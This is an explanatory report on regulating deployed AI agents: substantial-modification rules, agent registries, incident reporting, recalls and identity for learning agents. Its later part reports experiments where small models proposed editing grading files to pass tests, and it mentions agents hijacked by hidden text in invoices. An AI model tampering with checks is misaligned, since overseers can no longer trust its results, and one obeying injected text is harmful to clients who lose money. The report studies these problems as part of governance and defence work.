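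The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, a security law for digital products, is more relevant to ordinary software. CERRE notes that its definition of substantial modification has the same structure as the AI Act's. In its draft guidance, the European Commission considered whether a software update opens a new way to attack the product or makes a known attack more likely or more harmful. Adding the refund skill might well meet that test, since a hijacked agent could then send money to the attacker. The Commission announced the final guidance on 27 July 2026 in *Commission publishes new guidance to support timely Cyber Resilience Act implementation*. The guidance is not binding but contains 67 practical examples. The law's main duties apply from 11 December 2027. They could cover an invoice agent that customers install, but may not cover a service that runs only on the company's own servers.

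Testing an update can raise the same legal question as releasing it. The AI Act exempts research and testing before a system goes on the market, but not tests in real-world conditions. CERRE's analysis suggests that if the company gave a substantially modified credit agent to 1% of its clients, an authority could treat the trial either as research on the new version or as deployment of a modified system. In the second case, the company would need a new assessment before it could run the trial to find out whether the update worked. The Act allows real-world tests of high-risk systems, but it requires a testing plan, registration and the informed consent of the people affected, which is a lot to arrange for a routine update.

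### Fixed thresholds or case-by-case judgement

A fixed threshold is predictable. A company can work out whether it has used a third of the original computing power without hiring a lawyer, and two authorities should reach the same answer. The threshold also protects small developers, who would otherwise face a provider's duties whenever they adapted a model.

But computing power is a poor measure of what a change does to an agent. Giving the invoice agent access to a bank account requires no training. Modest fine-tuning can alter how a model treats dangerous requests, while much more fine-tuning might only teach it another language. The Commission's research centre, the JRC, has examined measuring the change in behaviour instead. An evaluator could compare the original and modified models' capabilities or their answers to individual questions, or use features of the modification as a proxy.

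A behavioural threshold also needs numerical cutoffs, and it can detect only the changes that its tests measure. Someone has to pay for the tests, and a provider that knows the questions can prepare for them.

Case-by-case judgement can take account of an agent's permissions, its users and the harm it could do. But the provider usually judges first, and it saves money by deciding that a change is minor. Even an honest provider may be unsure. In CERRE's recruitment example, a company might extend a system from entry-level jobs to all jobs, retrain it on the latest year of applications, or lower the score a candidate needs for the shortlist. Each change could alter who gets an interview, but the Act doesn't make clear whether any of them makes the system a new one.

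CERRE recommends defining substantial modification through general criteria, a list of the kinds of change that can alter risk, and examples of changes that do and do not qualify, with numerical thresholds where feasible. It urges the Commission not to make the definition so broad that companies stop improving their systems. Apple, Microsoft and Booking.com are among the CERRE members that gave support or input to the series. They would benefit from a narrow definition, although CERRE states that the work is independent. The concern about a broad definition is still reasonable, because a company that faces a new assessment for every repair will make fewer repairs. The Commission was still preparing its guidelines when CERRE published the paper in June 2026.

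For agents, fixed rules seem most useful where a change is easy to recognise and likely to matter, such as a new permission to spend money or a different model. A company can detect such changes automatically by comparing the manifests of the old and new versions. Changes to instructions need judgement, because their effect has little to do with their size.

### Whether small changes can escape every threshold

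Suppose the credit agent's original rate of wrong payments is 1 in 10,000, and each update makes them 5% more frequent. After 15 updates the rate has more than doubled (1.05^15 ≈ 2.08), and the fleet misdirects about 42 payments a day instead of 20. The company's 30,000-run trial, with its limit of seven errors, would have only about a 4% chance of stopping an update that was 5% worse than the version before it.

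Under the AI Act, a provider could argue that none of the 15 updates was substantial by itself, because the definition refers to "a change", in the singular. But the definition measures that change against the initial assessment, not last month's version, so an authority could reply that the fifteenth update left the system outside what the provider had assessed. CERRE proposes periodic checks of whether a series of small updates adds up to a substantial modification, but warns that they would be an additional burden.

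The compute threshold has a similar gap. A company that modified a model three times, each time with 30% of the original computing power, would have used 90% in total. If the Commission judged each modification separately, none would cross the threshold. SB 53 avoids this problem when it defines a frontier model, because later fine-tuning and other material modifications count towards the 10^26 operations, but it has no such rule for deciding when a frontier model counts as substantially modified. The FDA's guidance deals with accumulation most directly, since the manufacturer has to describe the combined effect of all planned changes before making the first.

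An update can also avoid being treated as a new system because its effects appear in other systems. CERRE describes a hospital where one system estimates a patient's risk before surgery, and two others use that estimate to advise on anaesthetic doses and to decide when to raise an alarm after the operation. The first system's provider improves its accuracy for elderly patients, under a plan declared in advance. This update probably does not count as substantial. But nobody has validated the other two systems on the new estimates, and the alarm may work less well. Comparing the alarm system with its approved version would not reveal the problem, because its own software has not changed. The hospital would have to test the three systems together.

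According to Mondaq, the Commission's draft guidelines treat linked AI systems, including agents that coordinate their actions, as a single system for classification if together they serve a high-risk purpose. This determines whether the duties apply, but not which of several providers has to reassess the combined system.

Many general-purpose agents have never had a conformity assessment, which CERRE points out leaves the test for substantial modification without a baseline. An office assistant might begin by summarising CVs and end up comparing candidates, because staff gradually ask more of it or because it takes on the task while pursuing a broader goal. This can happen without anyone releasing an update or deciding to use the assistant for recruitment. The rule that makes whoever modifies a system's purpose its new provider assumes that somebody modified the purpose, and CERRE considers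 it ill-suited to an agent whose purpose changes through its own actions.

Lonkar recommends testing periodically against a fixed reference. Such a check would catch the combined effect of the 15 small updates, because a rise from 20 wrong payments a day to 42 is very unlikely to be chance. The company would have to verify a full day's payments and keep the assessed version's test results for comparison. No law on this list requires such a check for the ordinary invoice agent. The company could still use the combination its manager approved in March as the reference, and change it only after a new approval, not after each routine update.

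## Registering, reporting and recalling deployed agents

The invoice company has traced the June complaint to release 1.4 of its invoice skill, which lets agents accept a new bank account whenever the supplier's name matches. Its manifests show that 2,600 of the 4,000 deployments use that release. Some of the 1,000 other businesses that took the skill from the marketplace probably use it too, but nobody has a list of them. To remove release 1.4, someone has to find the deployments that run it, warn the people it affects, stop it, and check that it is gone.

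How much of this the company can do alone depends on who governs the agents. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), distinguishes three situations. Under singular governance, one organisation controls every agent. Under federated governance, several organisations share an environment and agreed rules, and none can act directly on another's agents. In open environments, agents meet on public infrastructure with no central authority. The invoice company can replace the skill in its own fleet at once and ask the marketplace to warn the other businesses, but it cannot reach a copy in a stranger's private project.

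### What an agent registry would hold

A registry is a directory of agents that people other than the operator can consult. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) leaves open whether one should exist, but describes what its entries could contain. Identity binding connects an agent to a person or company that can be held responsible for it. A certificate makes a claim about the agent, such as which tools it can use or how much it may do without being asked. An agent ID ties this information to the particular agent someone is dealing with.

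An entry for the invoice agent could therefore give the company's legal name, an emergency contact, the versions and hashes in its manifest, and a certificate that the agent asks a person before paying a new account. Release 1.4 makes the certified claim false, so the issuer would have to revoke the certificate. Certificates are also unreliable if issuers don't check the claims they certify. Chan and colleagues cite the case of TrustARC, which certified websites' privacy policies, often without checking them. One study found that sites with its certificate were less trustworthy than sites without it.

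The bank needs the entry to show which version is requesting a payment, whether the company has withdrawn it, and whom to call. A regulator investigating a theft may also need to know which client the agent was working for. Chan and colleagues suggest that a trusted intermediary could hold clients' identities and disclose them only when there is good reason, much as internet providers can give subscriber details to criminal investigators.

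The list of deployments still running release 1.4 should stay private until the company has repaired them, because a forger who read it would know which 2,600 clients to send false invoices to. The company can still publish the hash of the bad release so that each of the other businesses can check its own copy.

### Which current systems record a version

Many organisations do not yet identify their agents separately. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) cites a survey in which only 21.9% of organisations gave agents separate identities. Another 45.6% ran them on shared access keys, and the rest let them use people's accounts. If all 4,000 invoice agents used one key, the bank couldn't tell which agent had sent a payment, let alone which version of the skill that agent had.

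Microsoft's registry record, which is still in beta, gives each agent an identifier, a display name and either owners or an application that manages it. It also has fields for when the agent was created and last modified. The only place for a version is an optional entry in an attached "agent card", whose format is flexible. An administrator can therefore find out who is responsible for an agent but may be unable to tell which version is running.

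Amazon's cloud business, AWS, has offered its own registry as a finished product since 6 August 2026, according to AWS's *Comprehensive registry migration guide*. Each entry has a status, such as draft, approved or deprecated, and AWS's *GetRegistryRecord* also lists a version number for the entry itself. During the trial period, any edit to an entry returned it to draft and required a new approval, InfoQ (2026) reported. This would encourage careful review of recorded changes, but if the invoice company replaced the skill without editing the entry, the approval would presumably stay in place.

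*Agent Name Service v2 (ANS)* (Courtney, Narajala and colleagues, 2026) proposes putting an agent's version into its name, as in "ans://v1.0.0.sentiment-analyzer.example.com", which combines a version number with an internet domain. After proving that it controls the domain, the operator receives a certificate for that exact version, and a public log records the registration so that any later alteration can be detected. Every change to the agent's code or configuration requires a new version number, certificate and log entry. The old version remains active beside the new one until the operator revokes it, and the draft sets no deadline for revocation.

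The proposal responds to a familiar problem, in which a supplier passes a security audit and then quietly updates its model while its certificate stays valid. But the log shows only which version the operator declared, which may not be the one running. A monitor compares the agent's published records with the log but doesn't inspect the program on the operator's servers. Courtney and colleagues leave the problem of proving which software is running to future work. The operator also couldn't register a change to a hosted model if the model's provider never announced it.

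The draft is not an official standard, and its six-month term ended on 15 October 2026. The domain company GoDaddy nevertheless runs a registry that follows this pattern and shows each agent's owner, publisher, version, certificates and log proofs on a public page.

The Coalition for Secure AI (2026), an industry group, proposes checking an agent's version when it acts. Each agent would receive a short-lived identity tied to a signature of its current code and model, and a service would verify this before every critical operation. If the signature also covered skills, the payment system could refuse any agent that still had release 1.4. For a hosted model, the provider would have to supply the signature.

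| System | What it identifies | Where the version appears | What a valid record shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's registration | An agent, with its owners and account | Optional, in the agent card | Who is responsible for the agent |
| AWS's registry | An entry for an agent or tool | A number for the entry itself | That someone approved the entry |
| Agent Name Service | A version at an internet domain | In the name | What the operator declared, and when |
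| Coalition for Secure AI's proposal | One short-lived agent | In a signature of code and model | What was running at the time of the check |

None of these systems alone connects release 1.4 of a skill with every deployment that uses it. To make that connection, the registry would need to accept the whole manifest and let authorised people search it by component. *OpenAgenet / OAN White Paper* (2026) argues that without a signed and versioned identity, nobody can tell an accepted agent from an outdated copy.

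### Binding rules and guidance

In the United States, most of the work on agent identity comes from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency that writes technical standards and guidance. NIST started its AI Agent Standards Initiative in February 2026. ANSI's *NIST Launches AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026) lists the initiative's three aims as industry-led standards, open-source protocols, and research on agents' security and identity. In the same month, NIST's *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026) asked organisations how they might identify agents and which information about an agent is essential, and it drew more than 600 responses.

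*Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth et al., 2026), published on 27 October, sets out ten NIST principles. According to Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*, every agent should have its own identity, which investigators can trace to whoever launched it. Its access should be minimal, temporary and revocable, and its actions should be recorded in a log that it cannot alter. An agent running release 1.4 could meet all these requirements and still make wrong payments, which the log would record. To find the cause, the operator would have to add the version to the log. NIST acknowledges that current technology does not fully meet every principle, and it plans a detailed practice guide.

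Singapore's governance framework for agentic AI, published in January 2026, advises organisations to limit an agent's powers before deployment, make particular people accountable, apply technical controls throughout the agent's life, and help users act responsibly. An operator that followed it would keep testing after an update, but the framework is guidance and carries no penalty. The Australian report contains no government commitments or policy recommendations, but the invoice company can use it to work out who can act on each risk.

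The binding Chinese rules that Otsuka and colleagues list mainly concern generated content and online services. Since September 2025, providers in China have had to label AI-generated content, including through hidden data that identifies its producer. If the invoice agent wrote to a Chinese supplier, such a label could show that an AI system produced the message, but not which version. The EU's AI Act has a similar gap. Article 50 requires providers to let people know that they are dealing with an AI system, but the notice doesn't change when the system is updated.

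| Rule or document | Binding | What it asks | Effect on an update |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 50 | Yes | Tell people that they are dealing with AI | No need to name the new version |
| China's labelling measures | Yes | Label generated content | The label identifies the producer, not the version |
| SB 53 and RAISE | Yes, for frontier developers | Report on new models and critical incidents | New report if the modification is substantial |
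| Singapore's framework | No | Limit, test and control agents | Controls continue after release |
| NIST's identity principles | No | Make agents traceable and their access revocable | Traceability must survive the update |
| Australian report | No | No duties, only analysis | Helps to identify who can act |

### Who must hear about an incident

The two American state laws impose the clearest binding duties to report AI incidents, but they cover only the developers of frontier models. California's SB 53 gives a developer 15 days after discovering a critical safety incident to report it to the state's emergency office, or 24 hours to alert an authority if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. From 1 January 2027, New York's RAISE Act will require large developers to report within 72 hours. The invoice fleet makes 600,000 runs in 72 hours and three million in 15 days, so a report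 at the deadline would do little to limit a fault like this one. It would mainly warn others and help regulators recognise a pattern.

Neither law would require a report about release 1.4. The invoice company doesn't develop frontier models, and wrong payments to suppliers are not critical safety incidents. In California, these include deaths or injuries from a loss of control over a model, and harm from a catastrophic risk. The AI Act will also require providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents, normally within 15 days, or within two days for a widespread infringement. These duties won't apply before December 2027, and the ordinary invoice agent is probably not high-risk.

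Federal guidance also doesn't cover this fault. On 16 October 2026, NIST and two security agencies, the NSA and CISA, published ten voluntary practices for incidents during the training and evaluation of agents, which deployers can use too. The document calls AI "super intelligence" (SI), the term federal agencies must now use. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* explains that an "SI control incident" requires significant uninstructed actions that undermine the operator's rules or safeguards. If an attacker hijacks an agent with hidden text in an invoice, its actions count as instructed, because the attacker directed them. An agent that follows the faulty skill is also obeying an instruction that the company itself installed. The client loses the same money in each case, so the company shouldn't use this definition to decide whom to warn.

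Contracts therefore matter more than statutes. The company should tell its clients and the bank at once, and tell the skill's author and the marketplace so that they can warn other users. The clients can rely on whatever notice period their contracts contain. The other 1,000 businesses have no contract with the company, and probably none with the author of a free skill. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* reports that participants at a NIST workshop in May 2026 called for stronger contract terms on incident notices and vendors' responsibilities. They also stressed the need for detailed records of deployed models, agents and outside dependencies. Without such records, a business that receives a warning about release 1.4 may not know that the warning applies to it.

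Voluntary notice can take months. Parnes (2026), in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, gives examples in which outside parties learned of incidents involving agents after 72 days, 84 days and about four months. Parnes is an executive at a security company and has a commercial interest in the subject. A few examples also can't show how long notice usually takes. But in 84 days the invoice fleet could make 16.8 million more runs.

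### One incident or thousands

Suppose agents running release 1.4 at 260 clients have sent 300 payments, averaging 900 euros, to the wrong accounts. That leaves an engineer one fault to repair and an accountant 300 payments to recover. The company has to warn all 2,600 clients, because the other 2,340 deployments contain the same instruction and have not yet received a forged invoice that triggers the fault.

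How incidents are counted can decide whether anyone has to report them. If a law required a report for any incident that cost more than 10,000 euros, none of the 300 payments would reach the threshold by itself, although together they cost 270,000 euros. SB 53 has the same problem at a much larger scale. Its definition of catastrophic risk includes more than $1 billion in damage from "a single incident", but the law doesn't specify whether the same fault in many deployments counts as one incident. A developer could argue that four million thefts of $300 each were separate incidents, even if one bad update had caused them all.

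The better rule would require one report for each cause, giving the faulty component's version and content hash, the number of deployments that contain it, and the harm so far. The company would update these figures as it learned more and file a separate report if it found a second fault. The legal threshold would apply to the total harm, so an operator couldn't avoid it by dividing the harm among clients.

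If 260 clients each reported a wrong payment to a public register, the reports might look like unrelated errors. Chan and colleagues suggest including the agent's ID in each report, which would let the register group the reports if the ID could be traced to the agent's version. They also propose that agents could report problems they notice in other agents. This could reveal faults that the operator can't observe, but thousands of copies might report the same event within minutes, and attackers could submit false reports to distract investigators. The register would therefore need ways to merge duplicates and check who filed each report.

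### Stopping a version and confirming that it has gone

The company can stop release 1.4 most quickly by disabling the skill or holding payments to new accounts. It can also revoke the agents' credentials at the bank. ExecutiveGov reports a warning from the workshop that isolating one computer may not contain an agent with access to several tools and services.

Products can offer more than one way to stop an agent, and administrators need to know which one they are using. In Microsoft's system, blocking an agent in the registry prevents people from installing or using it in supported Microsoft 365 products. Disabling the agent's identity prevents it from getting access tokens. The security company Semperis explains that if an administrator only disables the identity, the agent still appears in the registry and people can try to use it, but authentication should fail.

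Agents in Microsoft's system can also share a blueprint, a template that holds the credentials for every identity made from it. Microsoft says that permissions granted to the blueprint apply to all these identities. Removing the shared credential would presumably cut off the whole group, including the 1,400 invoice agents that don't have the fault. The company running the agents could avoid this by using a separate blueprint for each release, but it would have to move agents between blueprints at every update.

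Others can learn from the Agent Name Service that a version is no longer valid. Revocations are meant to appear in the certificate records within five minutes. But revocation doesn't delete or halt a program, so it works only if the bank checks the certificate and refuses the agent. The draft requires a new version number when an operator returns to older code, so the code of version 1.0.0 could reappear as 1.0.2, and only a hash would show that the two were the same.

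After the company sends out the repaired skill, it should ask every deployment for a new manifest. Perhaps 2,540 of the 2,600 confirm the change, while 60 don't answer because a client has switched off a computer or blocked the connection. The company cannot count those 60 as repaired, but it can revoke their bank access until they report the new hash, so that an old copy can't make payments when it comes back online. Similarly, the federal practices say that operators should confirm containment before agents resume work, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*.

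A client or an outside auditor should be able to check the result, since the company has an interest in declaring the problem solved. The hashes would show that the agents no longer ran the faulty release, but to check that the fault was fixed, the auditor would have to send the repaired agents test invoices with a familiar supplier name and a new bank account.

### A defect in every car: Waymo's school-bus recall

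American vehicle law already treats a software fault as a fleet-wide problem. A manufacturer that finds a safety defect must report it to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration within five working days. The manufacturer gives the number of vehicles covered by the recall and the remedy, then files regular figures on how many it has repaired.

In December 2025 Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, filed a recall for 3,067 vehicles because their software could let them drive past a stopped school bus while its warning lights were flashing. The school district in Austin, Texas, had counted 19 such events since the start of the school year. The recall covered every car with the affected software, including cars that had never met a school bus, because they could make the same error when they did. The filing listed one defect and 3,067 vehicles, much as a report on release 1.4 would list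 one instruction and 2,600 deployments.

Waymo had updated all the cars by 17 November, without workshop visits and before it filed the recall, so the filing mainly served as a public record of the defect and the repair. But the district said that five of the events had happened in November, after Waymo had told it about software updates meant to solve the problem. Although Waymo could verify which software each car had, only tests and further driving could show whether the cars now stopped for school buses.

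The invoice company has no comparable regulator, so nobody would require it to state how many deployments had release 1.4 or to publish how many it had repaired. Only operators that keep accurate manifests could practically meet a similar duty for agents, which is an argument for requiring manifests first.

### When a provider withdraws a hosted model

A hosted model is much easier to recall than a skill, because the provider can stop serving it. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models. The withdrawal took effect without customers having to find or delete anything, and Anthropic restored the models on 1 July. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) treats the order as part of a de facto licensing system.

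Customers who had built agents on those models had to manage without them for 19 days. If the invoice company had been one of them, 3.8 million runs would have needed another model or a person. At three minutes per invoice, doing the work by hand would have taken 10,000 hours a day, or about 1,250 full-time staff. The company could have switched to another model within minutes, but its March tests would have been little help in predicting how that model handled invoices. A customer that had already tested a second model would have had a safer alternative, provided the order didn't cover that model too.

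Before withdrawing a model, an authority should consider what depends on it. For a fault that leads agents to steal money, an immediate stop is probably worth the disruption. For a less urgent concern, the authority could give operators a few days to switch to another model, or block new customers while letting existing ones continue with narrower permissions. Either option would prolong some of the risk.

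### Copies that nobody can recall

No provider can switch off an open-weight model once people have downloaded it. The developer can remove the files from its own site, publish a warning and release a better version, but existing copies keep working, and people may have renamed them. The same is true of copied skills.

This has an advantage for operators. If the invoice company ran an open-weight model on its own servers, an order like the one in June, given only to the developer, could not stop its agents overnight. But if someone discovered a dangerous flaw in the model, the developer would have no list of users to warn.

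Agents on people's own computers are hard to track even within one organisation. According to @IT's Japanese-language article *ヒューマン・イン・ザ・ループ万能説崩壊 NISTが提唱するAIエージェント運用のあるべき姿*, NIST warned in August 2026 that when such agents act through a user's account, it is hard to track which agent did what through a central register. Chan and colleagues point out that no intermediary can monitor a locally run agent, so reports from those who deal with it could help to supply the missing information.

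Control then shifts to the services the agent needs. A bank can require a person to confirm the first payment to a new account, whichever agent requests it, even though the bank can't delete release 1.4 from anyone's computer. This protects clients whose operators never received the warning, and it also works against faults that nobody has found yet. However, it slows legitimate payments and can't prevent harm that happens outside the bank.

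### Objections to compulsory identifiers

Banks and governments could make identifiers compulsory by refusing to deal with agents that have none. Privacy is a serious objection. In their 2024 paper on IDs, Chan and colleagues warn that the times and details of an agent's activities could reveal its user even if the ID contained no name. Outside companies could track an ID across services, as cookies track people across websites, and governments could force operators to disclose the user's identity. The 2025 paper adds that a loss of anonymity could discourage whistleblowers.

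Operators can reduce this risk by showing each service only the information it needs and by changing IDs often, though frequent changes make it harder to connect an agent with its earlier mistakes. A recall can still work without a public record of users, because the bank only needs to know that an agent runs release 1.4 and how to reach its operator. The operator can find the client in its own records.

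A forged or stolen identifier could do more harm than no identifier, because investigators might trust it. Chan and colleagues worry about false accusations against people who lack the money or expertise to show that someone misused their ID, so they say nobody should treat an ID as conclusive evidence. Signed IDs do not prevent all fraud. The basic check in the Agent Name Service shows that an operator controls a domain, and the draft makes proof of the organisation behind it optional. A criminal could therefore register a domain that resembles a supplier's and obtain a genuine certificate for it.

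Compulsory registration would also burden small developers and people who run their own agents. Without special tools, a developer who corrected one line under the Agent Name Service would have to create a key, request a certificate, prove control of the domain and update the domain's internet records. The draft's software reduces these steps to a single command. Chan and colleagues see a hopeful precedent in Let's Encrypt, which automated certificates for websites. But somebody has to issue the identifiers, and *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) finds that no widely trusted issuer exists for agents. Automation also doesn't remove legal responsibility for a wrong entry, and a volunteer who publishes a free skill may not want to accept that responsibility.

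The last objection is that whoever runs a compulsory registry can exclude an agent from every service that requires registration, and a government that controls the registry could use it against critics or competitors. *Law at the Speed of AI* proposes an independent registry whose operator owes duties to a court or regulator. Courtney and colleagues would allow several competing registries, but they leave a full network of them to future work and admit that one company might run both a registry and the log meant to check it. Competing registries would also make warnings harder to spread, because a warning about release 1.4 would have to reach every registry.

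These objections are strongest against giving every agent and user an ID. Chan and colleagues would let agents without IDs continue to use services, perhaps with lower limits on what they can do. A narrower duty could apply to operators of large fleets that move money or contact people. They would keep manifests, register the versions in use and a contact who can stop them, and report how many deployments they had repaired after a serious fault. The invoice company would have to register, but its clients could remain private. A person running one agent at home would have no new duty.

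## Identity for agents that keep learning after deployment

A register of versions works best if a deployed agent stays the same until someone updates it, but many agents learn as they work. The invoice agent saves notes about suppliers, other agents write skills for themselves, and some can retrain part of their own model. *Governable Individuals* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of ASPIRE, an agent from the chip maker NVIDIA that writes new robot skills from records of its own attempts. Its success rate on unfamiliar long tasks rose from 4% to 31% without human help. An operator who banned such learning would lose much of the agent's value.

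Labels and hashes both fail to identify an agent that keeps learning after deployment. The label stays the same whatever the agent learns, and a hash of its memory or weights soon stops matching the approved version. The agent's permissions also become outdated, because the operator granted them for its original skills and may never review them when it learns new ones.

### Identity as a signed statement

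Qin and colleagues, who also ran the staged-upgrade experiment on a simulated robot arm, propose defining an agent by what its operator has authorised. Of the four senses of "the same", theirs is closest to authority. Before deployment, the operator writes a machine-readable statement of the agent's purpose, what it must never do, the upper limit of its authority, its permitted skills, the kinds of memory it keeps, the bodies it may control (if it runs robots), who may update it and how auditors can check it. The hash of this statement is the agent's identity. The statement excludes the model's weights and the content of the memory, so they can change without affecting the hash.

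A separate program, the gate, enforces the statement. It intercepts each action the model proposes, works out what the action would do, and blocks it if the statement doesn't allow that effect, whatever the action is called. If the invoice agent called an action "correct a typo" but it would replace a supplier's bank account, the gate should treat it as a change of bank account.

Suppose the invoice agent notices that some suppliers send one invoice in two parts, and writes a skill to combine them. The skill declares that it needs to read the mailbox and the accounting system. The gate finds both in the statement, so it admits the skill without asking anyone and records the admission in a signed log. The identity hash stays the same. The gate still checks each action when the skill runs, in case the declaration was incomplete.

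If the agent's skill also corrects suppliers' bank details in the accounting system, which the statement doesn't allow, the gate refuses the skill. To admit it, the operator has to sign a new statement, which produces a new public hash. In the more detailed companion report, *Governed Individuation* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026), the signature covers the old hash, the new statement, the reason, the time and a single-use number, so nobody can reuse the signature for another change. Without a signature, an agent can give up a power but can't exchange it for another.

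The group's designs differ on whether a new skill changes an agent's identity. *Governable Individuals* includes the list of permitted skills in the hashed statement, yet lets the agent add skills within its authority without changing the hash. This is consistent only if the list names broad abilities rather than individual skills. The companion report leaves skills out of the hash. In *ICAN-Deploy* (2026), by the same group, adding the name of a new ability changes the hash, but upgrading an existing one never does. An agent would therefore have the same identity with release 1.4 or 1.5 of the invoice skill, and the hash would not help find the 2,600 deployments with the fault.

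*Episodic-to-Semantic Consolidation Without Identity Drift* (2026) presents a similar separation as an advantage because it lets an agent learn from experience without invalidating its certificate. But the certificate, like a manifest that leaves out memory, would also stay valid after the agent learned false bank account details.

### What the tests found

Qin and colleagues first tested how well four gates recognise forbidden effects by giving each the same 32 forbidden actions in a software environment. A gate that checked only names admitted 75% of them. One that searched for forbidden text admitted 50%, and one that worked out in advance which files an action would affect admitted 25%. A gate that traced what each action did as it ran admitted none.

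The 32 forbidden actions were not a random sample. The researchers wrote them, and when they built the last gate, they already knew that some of these actions had defeated the simpler gates. Even with a random sample, a gate that wrongly admitted 9% of forbidden actions would have about a 5% chance of stopping all 32. The test also covered only effects on computer files, so it can't show how well a gate would judge payments or a robot's movements.

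In a related test, two small models were asked to repair faulty programs and were repeatedly told that their work was still failing. One model proposed changing the grading files in 27% of runs, and the other in 31%. The gate blocked all these changes. On one task that the model Qwen could solve honestly, it succeeded in all 12 runs with the gate and in nine of 12 without it. On the tasks where tampering was most common, neither model found a real repair with or without the gate.

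An agent that had learned its limits might not need a gate. Qin and colleagues examined this with 14 scenarios, most of them about a robot choosing what to do, and ran each five times with different random seeds. Three small models wrote a general rule from records of actions the gate had refused, then faced new scenarios with or without the rule. For comparison, the team also gave the models records with the reasons for the refusals mixed up.

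| Model | Forbidden choices without a rule | With the model's own rule | With mixed-up reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 34% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 43% | 26% | 22% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 55% | 43% | 28% |

The mixed-up records worked at least as well as the rule, so the models apparently became more cautious in general without learning the particular limits. In another test, Mistral with its rule also avoided 26% of permitted actions that resembled forbidden ones.

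This result is tentative. With only seven new tasks per model, none of the reductions from the rule was statistically significant. In a repeat of the experiment with decisions about software, the rule cut Mistral's forbidden choices from 14% to zero and the mixed-up reasons had no effect, the opposite of the earlier result. The larger models GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash made no forbidden choices even without a rule, so the test could not show whether they would have learned one.

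The last test was whether an operator could notice from a model's answers that it had been replaced. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, which come from different providers, gave identical answers to 24 multiple-choice questions in each of three runs. Any two models that knew the approved answers would have matched, and so would a program that always chose option A, because A was always the approved answer. The result shows that this set of questions was too easy, not that such tests can't work. The statistical tests for hosted models do detect many substitutions, but Qin and colleagues are right that no test can reveal a difference in situations it doesn't cover.

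They also disclose that they built AEROS, the system they cite as evidence that the mechanisms can work together, and advise readers to take this into account. The gate that stopped all 32 actions is not part of AEROS. They know of no trial that has followed one agent through learning, updates, a transfer and recovery, with and without these controls. So nobody knows how much useful work an operator would lose by adopting the whole scheme.

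### What the guarantee covers

The companion report proves a limit on the risk that a learning agent exceeds its authority. If the gate makes n checks, the chance that at least one forbidden action gets through is at most

δ_A(n) + δ_impl + δ_hash,

where δ_A(n) is the chance that the gate misjudges an effect during those checks, δ_impl is the chance that something bypasses the gate, and δ_hash is the chance that someone substitutes another statement with the same hash. Nothing in the formula depends on what the agent has learned. A mistaken lesson may lead the agent to propose more forbidden actions, but the gate still checks each one.

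The proof requires a sound gate, one that underestimates what an action can do no more often than the error rate in δ_A allows. Qin and colleagues explain that such a gate is feasible for a restricted set of actions but impossible in general for arbitrary programs. The number of attempts also matters, because if agents across the fleet proposed 1,000 forbidden actions a day and the gate missed one in 1,000, about one a day would succeed.

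The gate must also check combinations of actions. In the report's example, an agent may read a secret and may send data over a network, but must not send the secret. If the invoice agent may read a client's salary records and may email suppliers, a gate that checks each action separately could let it email the salaries to suppliers.

The guarantee ensures that an agent stays within its authority, but not that it uses good judgement. If the statement allows the invoice agent to pay suppliers, the agent can pay the wrong supplier every day without exceeding its authority.

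### Three other views of a changed agent

In *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract*, Ruan (2026) proposes that an agent repeat a short set of tests after a minor update and keep its identity. After a major update, it would need full certification and a new identifier, and its contracts would have to end or pass to the new agent with the other parties' consent. The new identifier would warn everyone that old test results may no longer apply. But the operator would have to separate minor updates from major ones, and that line is as hard to draw here as it is for substantial modification in law. Ruan, who works for a foundation that promotes its own blockchain for agents, presents the idea as a topic for research.

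Tallam (2026), in *Layered Mutability*, doubts that one identifier can show whether an agent has stayed the same. The paper divides an agent into five layers: its original training, its later training in how to behave, its written self-description, its memory, and any changes to its weights in use. It estimates how hard each layer is to govern as

g = μc(1 − r) ÷ (o + 0.05),

where μ is how often the layer changes, c how strongly it affects later behaviour, r how easily someone can reverse a change, and o how easily someone can observe it. All four run from 0 to 1. For memory, Tallam suggests 0.70, 0.80, 0.35 and 0.55, which gives 0.61. The self-description changes more often, but because people can easily read and restore it, its score is only 0.02. These values are illustrations, not measurements.

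Tallam also tested whether restoring an agent's self-description restores its behaviour. The agent, which ran on GPT-4.1 mini, was first instructed to be careful. Tallam changed the instructions to favour quick decisions, let the agent collect memories of users who liked that style, and then restored the original instructions. Another model scored how decisive the agent's answers were on five tasks. The score rose from 2.0 to 7.0 after the change and fell to 5.4 after the restoration, so about two-thirds of the shift remained (3.4 of 5.0 points).

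A larger pilot with 240 answers from two small models, one from OpenAI and one from Anthropic, also found that answers stayed different after the restoration. But the memory consisted of 50 unrelated technical questions and answers, and Tallam acknowledges that the pilot can't separate the effect of memory from a general effect of added text. The pilot also set the original agent's variation to zero by definition, so it doesn't show how much answers would differ if nothing had changed. The results are a good reason to retest an agent after restoring an earlier statement, but the two-thirds figure may not apply to other agents.

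Tallam advises operators to "separate authorization to act from authorization to become", deciding both what an agent may do and how far it may change internally. Qin and colleagues would simply log a change that stays within the agent's authority, while Tallam, like Lonkar, would also periodically compare the agent's behaviour with a fixed baseline. The comparison could reveal a gradual rise in wrong payments, which the gate would allow.

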